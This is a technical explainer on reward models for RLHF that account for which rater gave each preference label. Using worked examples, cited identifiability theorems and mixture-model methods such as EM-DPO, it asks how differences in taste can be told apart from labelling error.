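# Reward models that account for who gave the rating: separating taste from error

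## What does a preference label mix together?

A preference label is one person's recorded choice between two answers to the same prompt. Companies and researchers who build language models collect tens of thousands of these labels from raters (also called annotators or labellers). They use the labels to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a prompt, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. Raters often disagree about the same two answers. They may want different things, or one of them may have been tired, careless or wrong about a fact, and the labels don't record which. Most reward models are pooled, meaning they learn from everybody's labels as if one person had given them all. In the last few years, researchers have proposed several kinds of reward model that account for who gave the rating, hoping to keep differences in taste and discard mistakes.

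*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the usual training procedure, RLHF, into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. An early and influential example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI researchers built with the help of 40 contractors and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). They trained one reward model on the contractors' comparisons, which covered about 33,000 prompts. The researchers acknowledged that InstructGPT followed the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and themselves.

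RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Learned rewards remain in use because no program can check, for example, whether a wedding toast is charming. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, still runs reinforcement learning against a reward model, but uses an existing open one instead of collecting new labels. Whatever that reward model learned from its training data passes on to the new system.

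### From scores to probabilities

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Write r(x, A) for the reward of answer A to prompt x. Then the chance that a rater chooses A over B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

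If A scores 1.85 and B scores 1.00, the difference is 0.85 and the probability that a rater chooses A is 1/(1 + e^−0.85), or about 0.70. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on the difference. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels probable. The penalty for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is about 0.36 if the rater chose A and about 1.2 if the rater chose B.

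The 0.70 could describe a single person whose choice varies from one comparison to the next. Fang and colleagues note that the formula follows if each option's value receives a new random disturbance at every comparison and the option with the higher total wins. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) instead treats the probability as the preference of a whole population, with each label a random draw from that population, so each person's choices could be perfectly consistent. The formula is the same under both interpretations, which is where most of the difficulty of telling taste from error starts.

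### Taste, error and the need for a standard

Taste here means a stable difference between raters in what they prefer. For example, one rater may consistently prefer a two-line answer while another prefers the full explanation. A label contains error when it differs from the rater's own settled or informed preference. Error can be random, like a misclick or a lapse of attention, or systematic. For instance, a rater who cannot spot false claims may pick the more confident answer every time.

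A label can only be wrong relative to some standard, and one possible standard is the rater's own judgement. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between the label and the rater's true internal judgement. Economists model choice in a similar way. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), each person has an underlying value for an option, and their actual choice reflects that value plus random noise that averages zero.

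A preference label can also reflect whether the rater got the facts right. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, traces a long line of models back to Dawid and Skene (1979). In these models, every item has one hidden true label, and the aim is to estimate how often each annotator departs from it. This is sensible when annotators are judging which of two answers gives the right boiling point for ethanol, but when they are comparing two poems, it automatically counts every minority opinion as a mistake. An early RLHF paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), noted that its comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, and that labellers who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent still disagreed a good deal.

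A label can be accurate by one of the two standards and wrong by the other. Suppose a rater prefers the better-written of two medical answers and has not noticed that it gives a dangerous dose. She would choose it again tomorrow, so the label accurately reflects her present judgement. But she would reverse her choice if she saw the correct dose, which makes the label a systematic error when measured against her informed preference. The dataset does not record what she would have chosen if she had known.

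Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreement between raters comes from individual taste, not annotation error. They studied two datasets in which several people had rated every pair of answers. Leaving aside slight preferences, raters favored opposite answers in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by apparent cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Ambiguous prompts, formatting and aesthetic preference were also frequent. Mistakes in the answers, which raters can miss or weigh differently, were a cause in 14% and 24% respectively.

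That conclusion is plausible, but the method does not fully support it. The researchers inferred the causes from the text, with only moderate agreement among themselves, and did not ask the raters to judge again. A difference in length gives two people a reason to disagree, but it does not show that either would make the same choice twice.

An older result is also weak evidence for this. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of two-way comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Removing the workers with the lowest agreement rates did not improve the reward model. If their disagreement had been pure noise, removing their labels might have helped, although the loss of data could have cancelled the gain.

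### Three populations with the same labels

Suppose many people compare answers A and B to one prompt, and 70% of the labels favour A. We can't tell from this figure alone what kind of population produced it. Here are three that would.

- **Population I.** Everyone is alike, and everyone chooses A with probability 0.7 each time.
- **Population II.** 70% of people always choose A, and 30% always choose B.
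- **Population III.** Half the people choose A with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.5.

Code a label as 1 for A and 0 for B. The variance of the labels is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in all three populations. Let p be one person's own probability of choosing A. The variance splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{0.21}_{\text{all labels}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{between people}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]}_{\text{within a person}}.$$

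In population I everyone has the same p, so the between-person part is zero. In population II every p is 0 or 1, so nobody varies from one occasion to the next and the within-person part is zero. In population III the values 0.9 and 0.5 each lie 0.2 from the average of 0.7, so the between-person part is 0.2² = 0.04. The within-person part is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17.

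The populations also differ in how often a person would give the same answer if they judged the pair again with no memory of their first choice. For a given p, this probability is p² + (1 − p)².

| Population | Between-person variance | Within-person variance | Chance of the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: everyone at 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| II: 70% at 1, 30% at 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 1.00 |
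| III: half at 0.9, half at 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

Two *different* people drawn at random agree 58% of the time in each of these populations. Ordinary agreement statistics compare one rater with another, so they can't distinguish the populations. Doing so requires repeated labels from the same people.

These three cases are points on a continuum. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous two-way choices reveal only the share choosing A. With a 70% share, the between-person variance can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.21. They also allow for people who have no preference and effectively flip a coin because the form forces them to choose. Up to 60% of the responses could be coin flips, because if the other 40% all favour A, the total is still 40% + 30% = 70%. They show that a larger sample or a better estimator does not help, because for any two populations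 that produce the same anonymous labels, every test based on those labels misidentifies at least one of the populations at least half the time.

Real raters look more like population III than like either extreme. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, and the similarity to 0.66 is a coincidence, since the comparisons covered many different pairs. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people repeat four language-labelling tasks after two weeks, using items known to provoke disagreement. The tasks did not involve preferences between answers, but people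 again were more consistent with themselves than with others while still often changing their labels. They agreed with their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and with one another 66.7% of the time.

Taste and error correspond only roughly to the between-person and within-person parts. The between-person part includes any stable difference between raters. Saravanan and colleagues point out that it may come from different readings of the instructions, and it would also include one rater's consistent failure to notice a wrong dose. The within-person part includes variation from people who are indifferent, perhaps like the half of population III who choose A with probability 0.5. A person with no preference makes no mistake by choosing differently another time. An error that everyone shares appears in neither part. For example, if a fluent falsehood raises every p from 0.4 to 0.7, the error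 shifts the average to 70%.

### Why a pooled model cannot tell them apart

A pooled Bradley–Terry model has one number to fit for this pair, the reward difference d. Averaged over the labels, its penalty is

$$-0.7\,\log \sigma(d) \;-\; 0.3\,\log \sigma(-d).$$

The penalty is smallest when σ(d) = 0.7, which means d = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The three populations affect the penalty only through the shares 0.7 and 0.3, so they all give the same reward difference and the same remaining penalty, 0.61. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general version. Apart from a constant, the Bradley–Terry training objective measures how far the model's predicted choice shares are from the actual shares for each pair, so it doesn't depend on who made which choice. Many developers discard even the shares. Zhang and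 colleagues describe taking a majority vote among each pair's raters before training as standard, and with enough raters this gives all three populations the same label, "A is better".

A probability of 0.70 correctly predicts the next anonymous label in every case, but it describes the individual people only in population I. Nobody in population II has a reward difference of 0.85, since everyone there is certain one way or the other. In population III, if each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula, half have a difference of log(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, and half have a difference of zero, so the average is 1.10, not 0.85.

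When training pushes the language model towards A, the result suits everyone in population I about equally, but 30% of people in population II get the answer they would always have rejected. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot that learns from mostly well-off students to leave out a grant for low-income students. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts those who needed the information. The researchers call the cause hidden context, meaning anything that influences the label but is missing from the reward model's input. Both the rater's identity and a momentary lapse of judgement are hidden context. A reward model fit to pooled data averages over both, and over many answers this averaging amounts to a voting rule, the Borda count.

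### Four ways to undo the pooling

The proposed alternatives fall into four families. Mixture models assume a small number of rater types, each with its own reward function, and estimate how common each type is. Models conditioned on the individual rater give each person a rater vector, a list of numbers that changes the reward the model predicts for that person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning, which infers such a vector from a handful of a person's labels and expresses the remaining uncertainty as a probability distribution. The method can therefore adapt to people who contributed nothing to the training data. Distributional reward models predict a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number, without representing individual raters.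 Their designers hope that a wide range will mark the answers on which people differ.

The families also need different data. Variational preference learning needs several labels known to come from the same person. A distributional model can train on anonymous labels, but these cannot be used to tell population I from population II.

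## What data can distinguish taste from error?

A quantity is identified by a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. If two populations that differ in the quantity would produce exactly the same data, it is not identified, and no method can recover it from such data. This definition ignores sample size and computing time, so estimating an identified quantity may still take an impractically large sample. Whether a quantity is identified also depends on what one assumes, for example that raters fall into exactly two types.

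Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't change whether taste can be distinguished from error, but giving each rater a different kind of task can. Suppose three populations of raters compare long answers with short ones.

- **Coin flippers.** Nobody has a preference, and every choice is random.
- **Two camps.** Half the people choose the long answer nine times in ten, and the other half choose the short one nine times in ten.
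- **Case by case.** Each person has a firm preference in every comparison and would always choose the same way again. But these preferences follow no pattern, so one choice gives no clue to that person's next choice or to anyone else's.

| What researchers record | Coin flippers | Two camps | Case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the long answer over a short one | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that one rater picks the same length in two different pairs | 50% | 82% | 50% |
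| Share choosing the long answer from one long and two equally good short ones | 33% | 44% | 33% |
| Chance that one rater chooses the same way when the same pair returns | 50% | 82% | 100% |

Only the last row separates all three.

### Anonymous single labels

For a single pair, anonymous labels show only the share of raters choosing each answer. Labels on many pairs can tell us more if the same answers recur and a model connects the pairs. Suppose two types of rater each follow their own Bradley–Terry model over the same n answers. There are then 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 reward differences for each type, plus the proportion of raters in the first type. The labels supply one share per pair, or n(n − 1)/2 in total. Four answers give six shares for seven unknowns, which is too few, while five answers give ten shares for nine unknowns.

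Having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that with at least five answers, almost every two-type population has only one solution, apart from swapping the names of the types. This is called generic identification. Exceptions exist, but parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of producing one.

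*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) had already proved that strict identification, which allows no exceptions, fails for two types. In its example, each type considers all the answers equally good except one, so a type is described by its probability of choosing that odd answer over any other. If this probability is 0.9 for half the raters and 0.5 for the other half, the odd answer wins 70% of the time against every other answer. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 also give 70%. Adding more answers doesn't help, because every new pair either repeats the 70% or splits evenly.

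Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe another exception, in which tastes cancel out. In one population, half the raters like answers X and Y much better than the other answers, and the other half like both much less. In a second population, half the raters love X and dislike Y, and the other half do the reverse. Raters split 50:50 on every pair in both populations, even though only those in the second distinguish between X and Y.

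Exact coincidences like these are rare in practice, but near-coincidences are not, and in those cases very different populations produce almost the same shares. The theorem also covers only two types and assumes that raters compare every pair from one list of at least five answers. A dataset with two answers per prompt does not meet that condition unless the reward model links prompts through features their answers share.

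*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity: The Necessity of Ternary Preferences* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies a model in which each answer has a list of features ψ, such as length and formality, and each rater has a list of weights β. The reward is the weighted sum β·ψ, and the weights can follow any distribution across raters. The paper proves that one choice between two answers from each rater is not enough to identify this distribution, even with infinitely many raters.

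The proof takes one line. Let half the raters have weights β and the other half −β, and let z be the difference between the two answers' features. The share choosing the first answer is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta\cdot z) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta\cdot z) = \tfrac12,$$

because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1. This holds for every pair and every β, so the shares can't distinguish strong opposing tastes from weak ones, or either from coin flipping.

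The problem also arises when the population is unevenly split. Two raters with opposite weights always contribute one expected vote to each answer, as two coin flippers would. Suppose 60% of raters like length and 40% dislike it equally strongly. Each answer's expected share of the votes is then the same as if 20% liked length and 80% flipped coins. Anonymous choices between two answers therefore can't determine how much of the disagreement is noise, even when the reward model is correct and the features vary without limit.

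Economists had met the same problem. Gautier and Kitamura (2009) show in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* that two-way choices reveal only the "odd part" of the taste distribution, which is the extent to which people with a given set of weights outnumber people with exactly the opposite weights. They recover the full distribution by assuming that everyone's weights lie on one side of some dividing plane, so that nobody has an exact opposite. This holds if one weight has the same known sign for everybody, as economists often assume about price. They also need features that vary over their whole possible range. When people compare chatbot answers, factual accuracy might serve the same purpose as price, provided that raters can recognise it, but length could not, because some raters prefer longer answers and others prefer shorter ones.

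Even under these assumptions, estimation is difficult because, as Gautier and Kitamura point out, small errors in the shares can become large errors in the estimated tastes. *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2020) proves that the distribution function and quantiles of the weights are not "regularly" identified in this model. Roughly, this means that errors in estimating them shrink more slowly than the usual one over the square root of the sample size. This applies, for example, to the fraction of raters who prefer longer answers, however slightly.

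The positive result for two types and the negative result for arbitrary distributions are compatible. Two types over five answers are described by nine numbers, and the probability that the types have exactly opposite preferences is zero. An arbitrary distribution has infinitely many unknowns, and raters with opposite preferences are common in it. For example, if the weights raters put on length follow a bell curve that extends to both sides of zero, many raters have a counterpart with the opposite weight. A method that recovers two types from anonymous labels therefore relies heavily on the assumption that there are only two.

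### Several labels linked to one rater

Linking labels means recording that the same person gave them, even if nothing else is known about that person. In the two-camps population, someone who chose the long answer in one pair will probably do so in the next. Each camp follows its taste 90% of the time, so the chance that a rater picks the same length twice is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, compared with 0.50 for coin flippers. If people's lapses are independent from one comparison to the next, any correlation between one rater's choices, beyond what the shares alone predict, must come from a stable difference between raters. Linked labels also show how strong that difference is. If each camp followed its taste only 75% of the time, the chance of picking the same length twice would fall to about 0.63.

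So the cancellation that makes anonymous labels insufficient no longer occurs once each rater gives two labels. Chidambaram and colleagues state their negative result for any finite number of two-way choices per rater, but their proof depends on each rater making only one.

Linked labels also make mixtures easier to fit. In their review of earlier methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain that researchers with anonymous data don't know whether two comparisons came from the same type. When researchers know that several did, they can often turn the fitting problem into linear algebra. One such method needs at least three comparisons from the same type.

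Estimating the tastes of one particular person takes far more. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a rater's weights are identified if the pairs differ in enough independent ways, because each pair gives a linear equation:

$$\beta\cdot z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here p is that rater's probability of choosing the first answer. With three features, three suitable pairs give enough equations. But a single label only records which answer won, so in practice estimating p takes many labels. The number of varied comparisons must also grow with the number of features, and a modern reward model represents an answer with thousands of features. This is why the models in later sections also use information from other raters.

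As with any stable difference between raters, the correlation may come from a consistent error instead of a taste.

### Choices among three or more answers

Even an anonymous choice from three answers links two judgments by the same person, since it shows that they put the chosen answer ahead of both others. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model makes the chance of choosing an answer proportional to the exponential of its reward. Suppose the two camps choose among one long answer and two equally good short ones. Raters who favour length by nine to one choose the long answer with probability 9/(9 + 1 + 1), or 82%. Those with the opposite taste choose it with probability (1/9)/(1/9 + 1 + 1), or 5%. The average is 44%, compared with 33% for raters choosing at random. Opposite tastes no longer cancel, because the first camp raises the share by 49 points and the second lowers it by only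 28. The excess is smaller when tastes are weaker. If each camp favoured its preferred length by three to one, the average would be 37%.

Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a general theorem by Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*. If each rater makes one choice among at least three answers, the whole distribution of weights is identified. The theorem also requires that the weights be independent of the answers a rater sees, that the distribution not have extremely heavy tails, and that the features vary in every direction around zero. Small variations are enough, whereas Gautier and Kitamura assume an unlimited range.

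This is compatible with another result by Zhao and Xia, who prove that choices among up to three answers do not strictly identify even two types. Their result concerns a fixed list of answers with no features. In their construction, all answers but one are tied, which leaves three unknowns: each type's attitude to the odd answer and the proportion of raters in each type. Two-way and three-way choices supply one equation each, and four-way choices supply the third. Zhao and Xia prove that choices among two, three and four answers together do identify two types. In the linear model, the same weights apply to an unlimited variety of answers, so each new set of three answers adds an equation.

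Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated raters who each made one choice. Each rater had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. The researchers used EM-DPO, their method for training one language model per inferred type. For the two opposite personalities, accuracy in predicting choices was 51.5% and 55.0% with two-way choices, and rose to 58.4% for both with three-way choices. For the third, it fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Training with the types known gave accuracies between 71% and 77%. The gains came where the theory predicts them, but they are modest, and some may simply reflect that a choice among three carries more information than a choice between two.

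### The same rater judging the same pair twice

Repeated labels from the same raters identify how much of the disagreement about a pair is stable, without assuming the Bradley–Terry formula or rater types. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the covariance between a rater's two labels on a pair equals the between-person variance. Equivalently, with labels coded as 0 and 1, this variance is half the difference between how often two different raters disagree and how often one rater disagrees with themselves. In population III of the previous section, these rates are 42% and 34%, so the between-person variance is 0.04.

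Somebody who splits 50:50 on repeated viewings could be torn between two options that each appeal to them, or could have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeats alone don't identify the share of people who pick at random, but adding a "no preference" option does.

They also calculate how much data would be enough to classify the disagreement about a pair. Suppose the true amount of stable disagreement is at least 0.1 from the chosen cut-off, on a scale from 0 to 1. For 95% confidence about one pair, their worst-case bound requires about 15,000 repeats and 61,000 single labels. In their simulations, with a margin of 0.13, they used 512 single labels and at most 64 repeats per pair, but no preference dataset has hundreds of labels for every pair. Estimating the average over a whole dataset takes far fewer labels per pair. With thousands of pairs, one second rater and one repeat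 for each would be enough, because the errors average out. Saravanan and colleagues likewise have in mind repeats on a small calibration subset.

The crucial assumption is that the second judgement is independent of the first, given the person's tastes. This fails if raters remember their earlier answers. In population I, where everyone chooses A with probability 0.7, self-disagreement falls from 42% to 31.5% if raters remember and repeat a quarter of their earlier answers. The formula then gives a between-person variance of 0.05, when the true variance is zero. A mood that lasts an afternoon also inflates the estimate if the rater makes both judgements that afternoon. Real changes of taste between the two sessions lower the estimate.

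### What it takes to learn an average reward

For a single model that serves everybody, a natural target is the answer with the highest average reward across people. Finding it also requires knowing something about who gave which label. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that anonymous two-way labels aren't enough to determine even how answers rank by average reward.

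For example, suppose 55% of labels favour A. If everyone chooses A with probability 0.55, the average reward difference is 0.20 in favour of A. If instead 60% of people choose A with probability 0.9 and 40% choose it with probability 0.025, the share of labels favouring A is still 55%, but the average difference is 0.15 in favour of B because the minority's preference is so strong. The theorem rules out a method that works for every population, but Shirali and colleagues allow that further assumptions might make it possible to find types in anonymous data, as the result for two types and five answers suggests.

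They also show what a little linking can achieve. Write Δ for one person's reward difference and Δ̄ for the average. The share choosing the first answer is approximately

$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

A pooled model keeps only the first term. When Δ̄ is positive, σ″ is negative, so differences between people pull the share towards 50% and the pooled model underestimates Δ̄. The second term is the first-order correction for this. It requires the variance of Δ, which can be estimated from two labels per rater but not from anonymous labels.

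To estimate the variance, the researchers train a model to predict the probability that one rater makes a particular combination of two choices, then give it the same pair twice. In population III, half the raters choose A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5, so the chance that a rater chooses A both times is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. Subtracting 0.49, the square of the overall share choosing A, leaves 0.04, the between-person variance of the choice probabilities. Dividing by σ′(Δ̄)² gives the approximate variance of rewards. The true average difference is 1.10. A pooled model estimates 0.85, and solving the corrected equation gives about 1.13.

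With much richer data, the answer can be exact. Suppose there are finitely many equally common types of rater, and one rater of each type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues construct a training loss that uses only the pairs on which all these raters agree and, given enough data, recovers the best policy for the average reward. In population III, two raters, one from each half, would both choose A with probability 0.45 and both choose B with probability 0.05. The ratio of these probabilities is 9, and its log, 2.20, is the sum of the two types' reward differences. Half of that sum is 1.10, the correct average difference.

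Discarding disagreements wastes half the pairs in this example, and the share wasted grows quickly with the number of types. If ten types each independently chose A with probability 0.7, they would be unanimous less than 3% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss that trains the language model directly on the labels must discard every disagreement.

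In a test with three simulated types, the researchers' loss raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. But they kept drawing labels for each pair until the types agreed, and the comparison does not count the labels they discarded. To use labels more efficiently, they suggest fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the results.

Developers can also reach the same target by using information about who gave each label. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that if developers can weight individuals' labels separately for each question, even ordinary pooled training can recover any weighted average of people's reward parameters. In population III, developers would already need to know who belongs to which half, and would draw 62.5% of the labels for this pair from the more decided half. The share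 choosing A would then be 75%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.10.

### The split depends on the assumed form of noise

The results on mixtures, three-way choices and average rewards all assume a formula that connects rewards to choices, usually the logistic one. If the formula is wrong, a model can count noise as taste even with unlimited data. The usual rule for choices among several answers implies that the relative chances of choosing one answer or another don't depend on which other answers are available. Fang and colleagues note that critics often call this assumption too restrictive, and that researchers use it because it is mathematically convenient.

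Suppose coin flippers, who have no preference, see one long answer and two short ones that they consider interchangeable. They first flip a coin between long and short, and if it lands on short, they pick either short answer. They therefore choose the long answer 50% of the time. Under the usual rule, people without preferences would choose it 33% of the time. The rule can produce 50% while keeping every pair evenly split only if people fall into two camps with opposing tastes of unlimited strength, so the model would wrongly infer that the coin flippers are extremely polarised.

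A similar ambiguity affects the strength of a preference. A careful rater with a mild preference and a careless rater with a strong one may both choose A 90% of the time. Choices between two answers identify only the reward difference multiplied by the rater's scale, the factor that sets how consistently choices follow rewards. Gautier and Kitamura fix the length of every weight vector at 1. Shirali and colleagues give everyone the same scale, so more consistent choices are treated as stronger preferences. In the 55% example, the minority's near-certain choices made B the better answer on average. If those choices were near-certain only because the minority was unusually attentive, A could be better.

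Some labels may not fit any such formula. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that responses range from stable preferences, through weak ones that people construct during the task, to answers with no preference behind them. According to the paper, the field does not yet have tools for assessing where a given label falls in this range. Collecting repeated labels from the same person avoids the logistic assumption but does not solve this problem, because someone who makes up a preference on first reading and remembers it will look consistent.

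### A taste for one particular answer

A rater who reliably prefers short poems might choose a long one because it describes the village where she grew up. She would choose it again next month, but if she judges the pair only once, her choice is indistinguishable from a mistake.

Linking this label to her other labels does not help, because none of them involves the village. The case-by-case population is the extreme version of this problem. If each rater sees each pair only once, this population's complete dataset has exactly the same probability distribution as the coin flippers', even with every label linked to a name, so no model of raters can distinguish the two populations, however many labels each person gives. Having each rater judge one pair a second time would distinguish them, because the coin flippers would reverse about half their choices and the case-by-case raters would reverse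 none.

Shirali and colleagues' correction has the same limitation. Its formula requires two judgements of the same pair, but their model can learn from linked labels on different pairs and extrapolate. If the training data contain no repeated judgements of the same pair, preferences of this kind do not affect the variance the model estimates.

A preference that applies to only one poem is little help in predicting choices about the next, so a reward model that misses it loses little accuracy on new answers. Missing it matters more when developers treat unexplained choices as a sign of carelessness. A person with firm but unpredictable preferences would then appear as unreliable as someone flipping a coin, and a filter meant to remove careless raters would remove both.

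## How do models with a few rater types work?

A mixture model with K rater types must infer each rater's type from the labels while it learns what each type prefers, because the data doesn't include the types.

### The likelihood of a mixture

Write η_k for the share of raters who belong to type k, and r_k for that type's reward. Suppose rater i gives m_i labels, and in label j chooses answer y⁺ over answer y⁻ for prompt x. The probability of the whole dataset is

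$$\prod_{i}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\prod_{j=1}^{m_i}\sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij},y^{+}_{ij})-r_k(x_{ij},y^{-}_{ij})\big).$$

The inner product is the chance that a type-k rater would make all of rater i's choices. The sum averages this chance over the types, and the outer product multiplies these averages across raters. Fitting the mixture means finding the shares and rewards that maximize the result.

The sum over types is outside the product over one person's labels, so a rater keeps the same type throughout. In the two-camps population, this formula gives a probability of 0.41 that a rater chooses the long answer in both of two different pairs. If the sum were inside the product, the model would draw a new type for every label, and the probability would be 0.25, the same as for coin flippers. That model would treat linked labels as anonymous, so it would have all the limits of anonymous data.

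Fang and colleagues call Bradley–Terry mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". One reason is that the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into a separate fitting problem for each type.

### Expectation-maximisation, step by step

We could fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to each group if we knew every rater's type, and we could work out which type each rater probably belongs to if we knew the rewards. We know neither, so expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

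1. **Expectation step.** Hold the rewards fixed and calculate each rater's probability of belonging to each type, using Bayes' rule:

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(\text{label } ij)}{\sum_{\ell}\eta_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(\text{label } ij)}.$$

2. **Maximisation step.** Set each share η_k to the average of γ_ik over all raters. Then refit each type's reward to everybody's labels, multiplying the penalty for each of rater i's labels by γ_ik.

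The two steps repeat until the estimates settle. If each refit runs to completion, the likelihood never falls from one round to the next.

Suppose there are two equally common types, one preferring long answers and the other short ones. A rater gives five labels, of which four fit type 1. If each type follows its taste with probability 0.8, the probability that this rater is type 1 is

$$\frac{0.8^4\times 0.2}{0.8^4\times 0.2+0.2^4\times 0.8}\approx 0.985.$$

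If each type follows its taste with probability 0.6, the same five labels give a probability of only 0.77. The result depends only on the lead, which is the number of labels favoring one type minus the number favoring the other, here 4 − 1 = 3. Each label of lead multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 when types follow their taste with probability 0.8, and by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 when they do so with probability 0.6. Reaching 0.985 therefore takes a lead of 3 at 0.8 and 11 at 0.6. The lead also builds more slowly when choices are noisier, so identifying a typical rater's type takes about 5 labels at 0.8 and about 55 at 0.6. Pairs on which the two types agree don't help identify the rater's type.

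In the maximisation step, all five labels enter type 1's refit with weight 0.985, including the one that fits type 2. That label counts as evidence that type-1 raters sometimes choose the other way, so it lowers the estimate of their consistency rather than being reassigned to type 2. This is how a mixture separates taste from random error when its assumptions hold.

How often raters follow their taste is usually unknown, so EM has to estimate it. In a very large population where both types follow their taste with probability 0.8 and everyone gives five labels, a starting guess of 0.6 rises to 0.70, 0.78 and then 0.80 over successive rounds.

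### EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues apply this procedure to language models in EM-DPO, which builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. It takes the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, and defines the reward as the logarithm of that ratio multiplied by a constant. In the experiments, each rater type had its own copy of Mistral 7B. K-means, a simple clustering algorithm, supplied the initial groups, and five rounds of EM refined them.

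One experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of national opinion polls. The researchers simulated 1,500 raters from four countries: 15% from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. Each rater answered 32 questions by drawing from their country's poll results, and another option, chosen at random, served as the rejected answer. EM-DPO's data showed which labels came from the same rater, but not which country the rater came from. The table shows the percentage of new simulated raters' choices that each method predicted correctly.

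| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| One model per k-means cluster | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| One model per country, countries known | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |

EM-DPO helped most in Britain, the smallest group, and did worse than the pooled model in Indonesia and Mexico. It averaged 73.5%, against 73.0% for the pooled model. Knowing the countries raised the average only to 74.0%, so the experiment left little room for any method to improve on the pooled model. The scoring also favoured the mixtures, because for each country the researchers reported whichever of the trained models had the largest average reward difference on that country's test data.

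On that second measure, the average reward difference between chosen and rejected answers, EM-DPO beat even the models trained with known countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it found further structure within the countries, but this is unlikely because the simulation drew each answer afresh from the country's poll results. Two simulated Mexicans therefore differed only by chance, and there were no subgroups to find. A model can also widen its reward differences just by becoming more confident, without predicting any more choices correctly.

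### Giving each rater a single type

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed hard clustering, which places every rater entirely in the best-fitting type. It replaces the weighted sum in the likelihood with a maximum:

$$\max_{r_1,\dots,r_K}\;\sum_i\;\max_{k}\;\sum_j \log\sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij},y^{+}_{ij})-r_k(x_{ij},y^{-}_{ij})\big).$$

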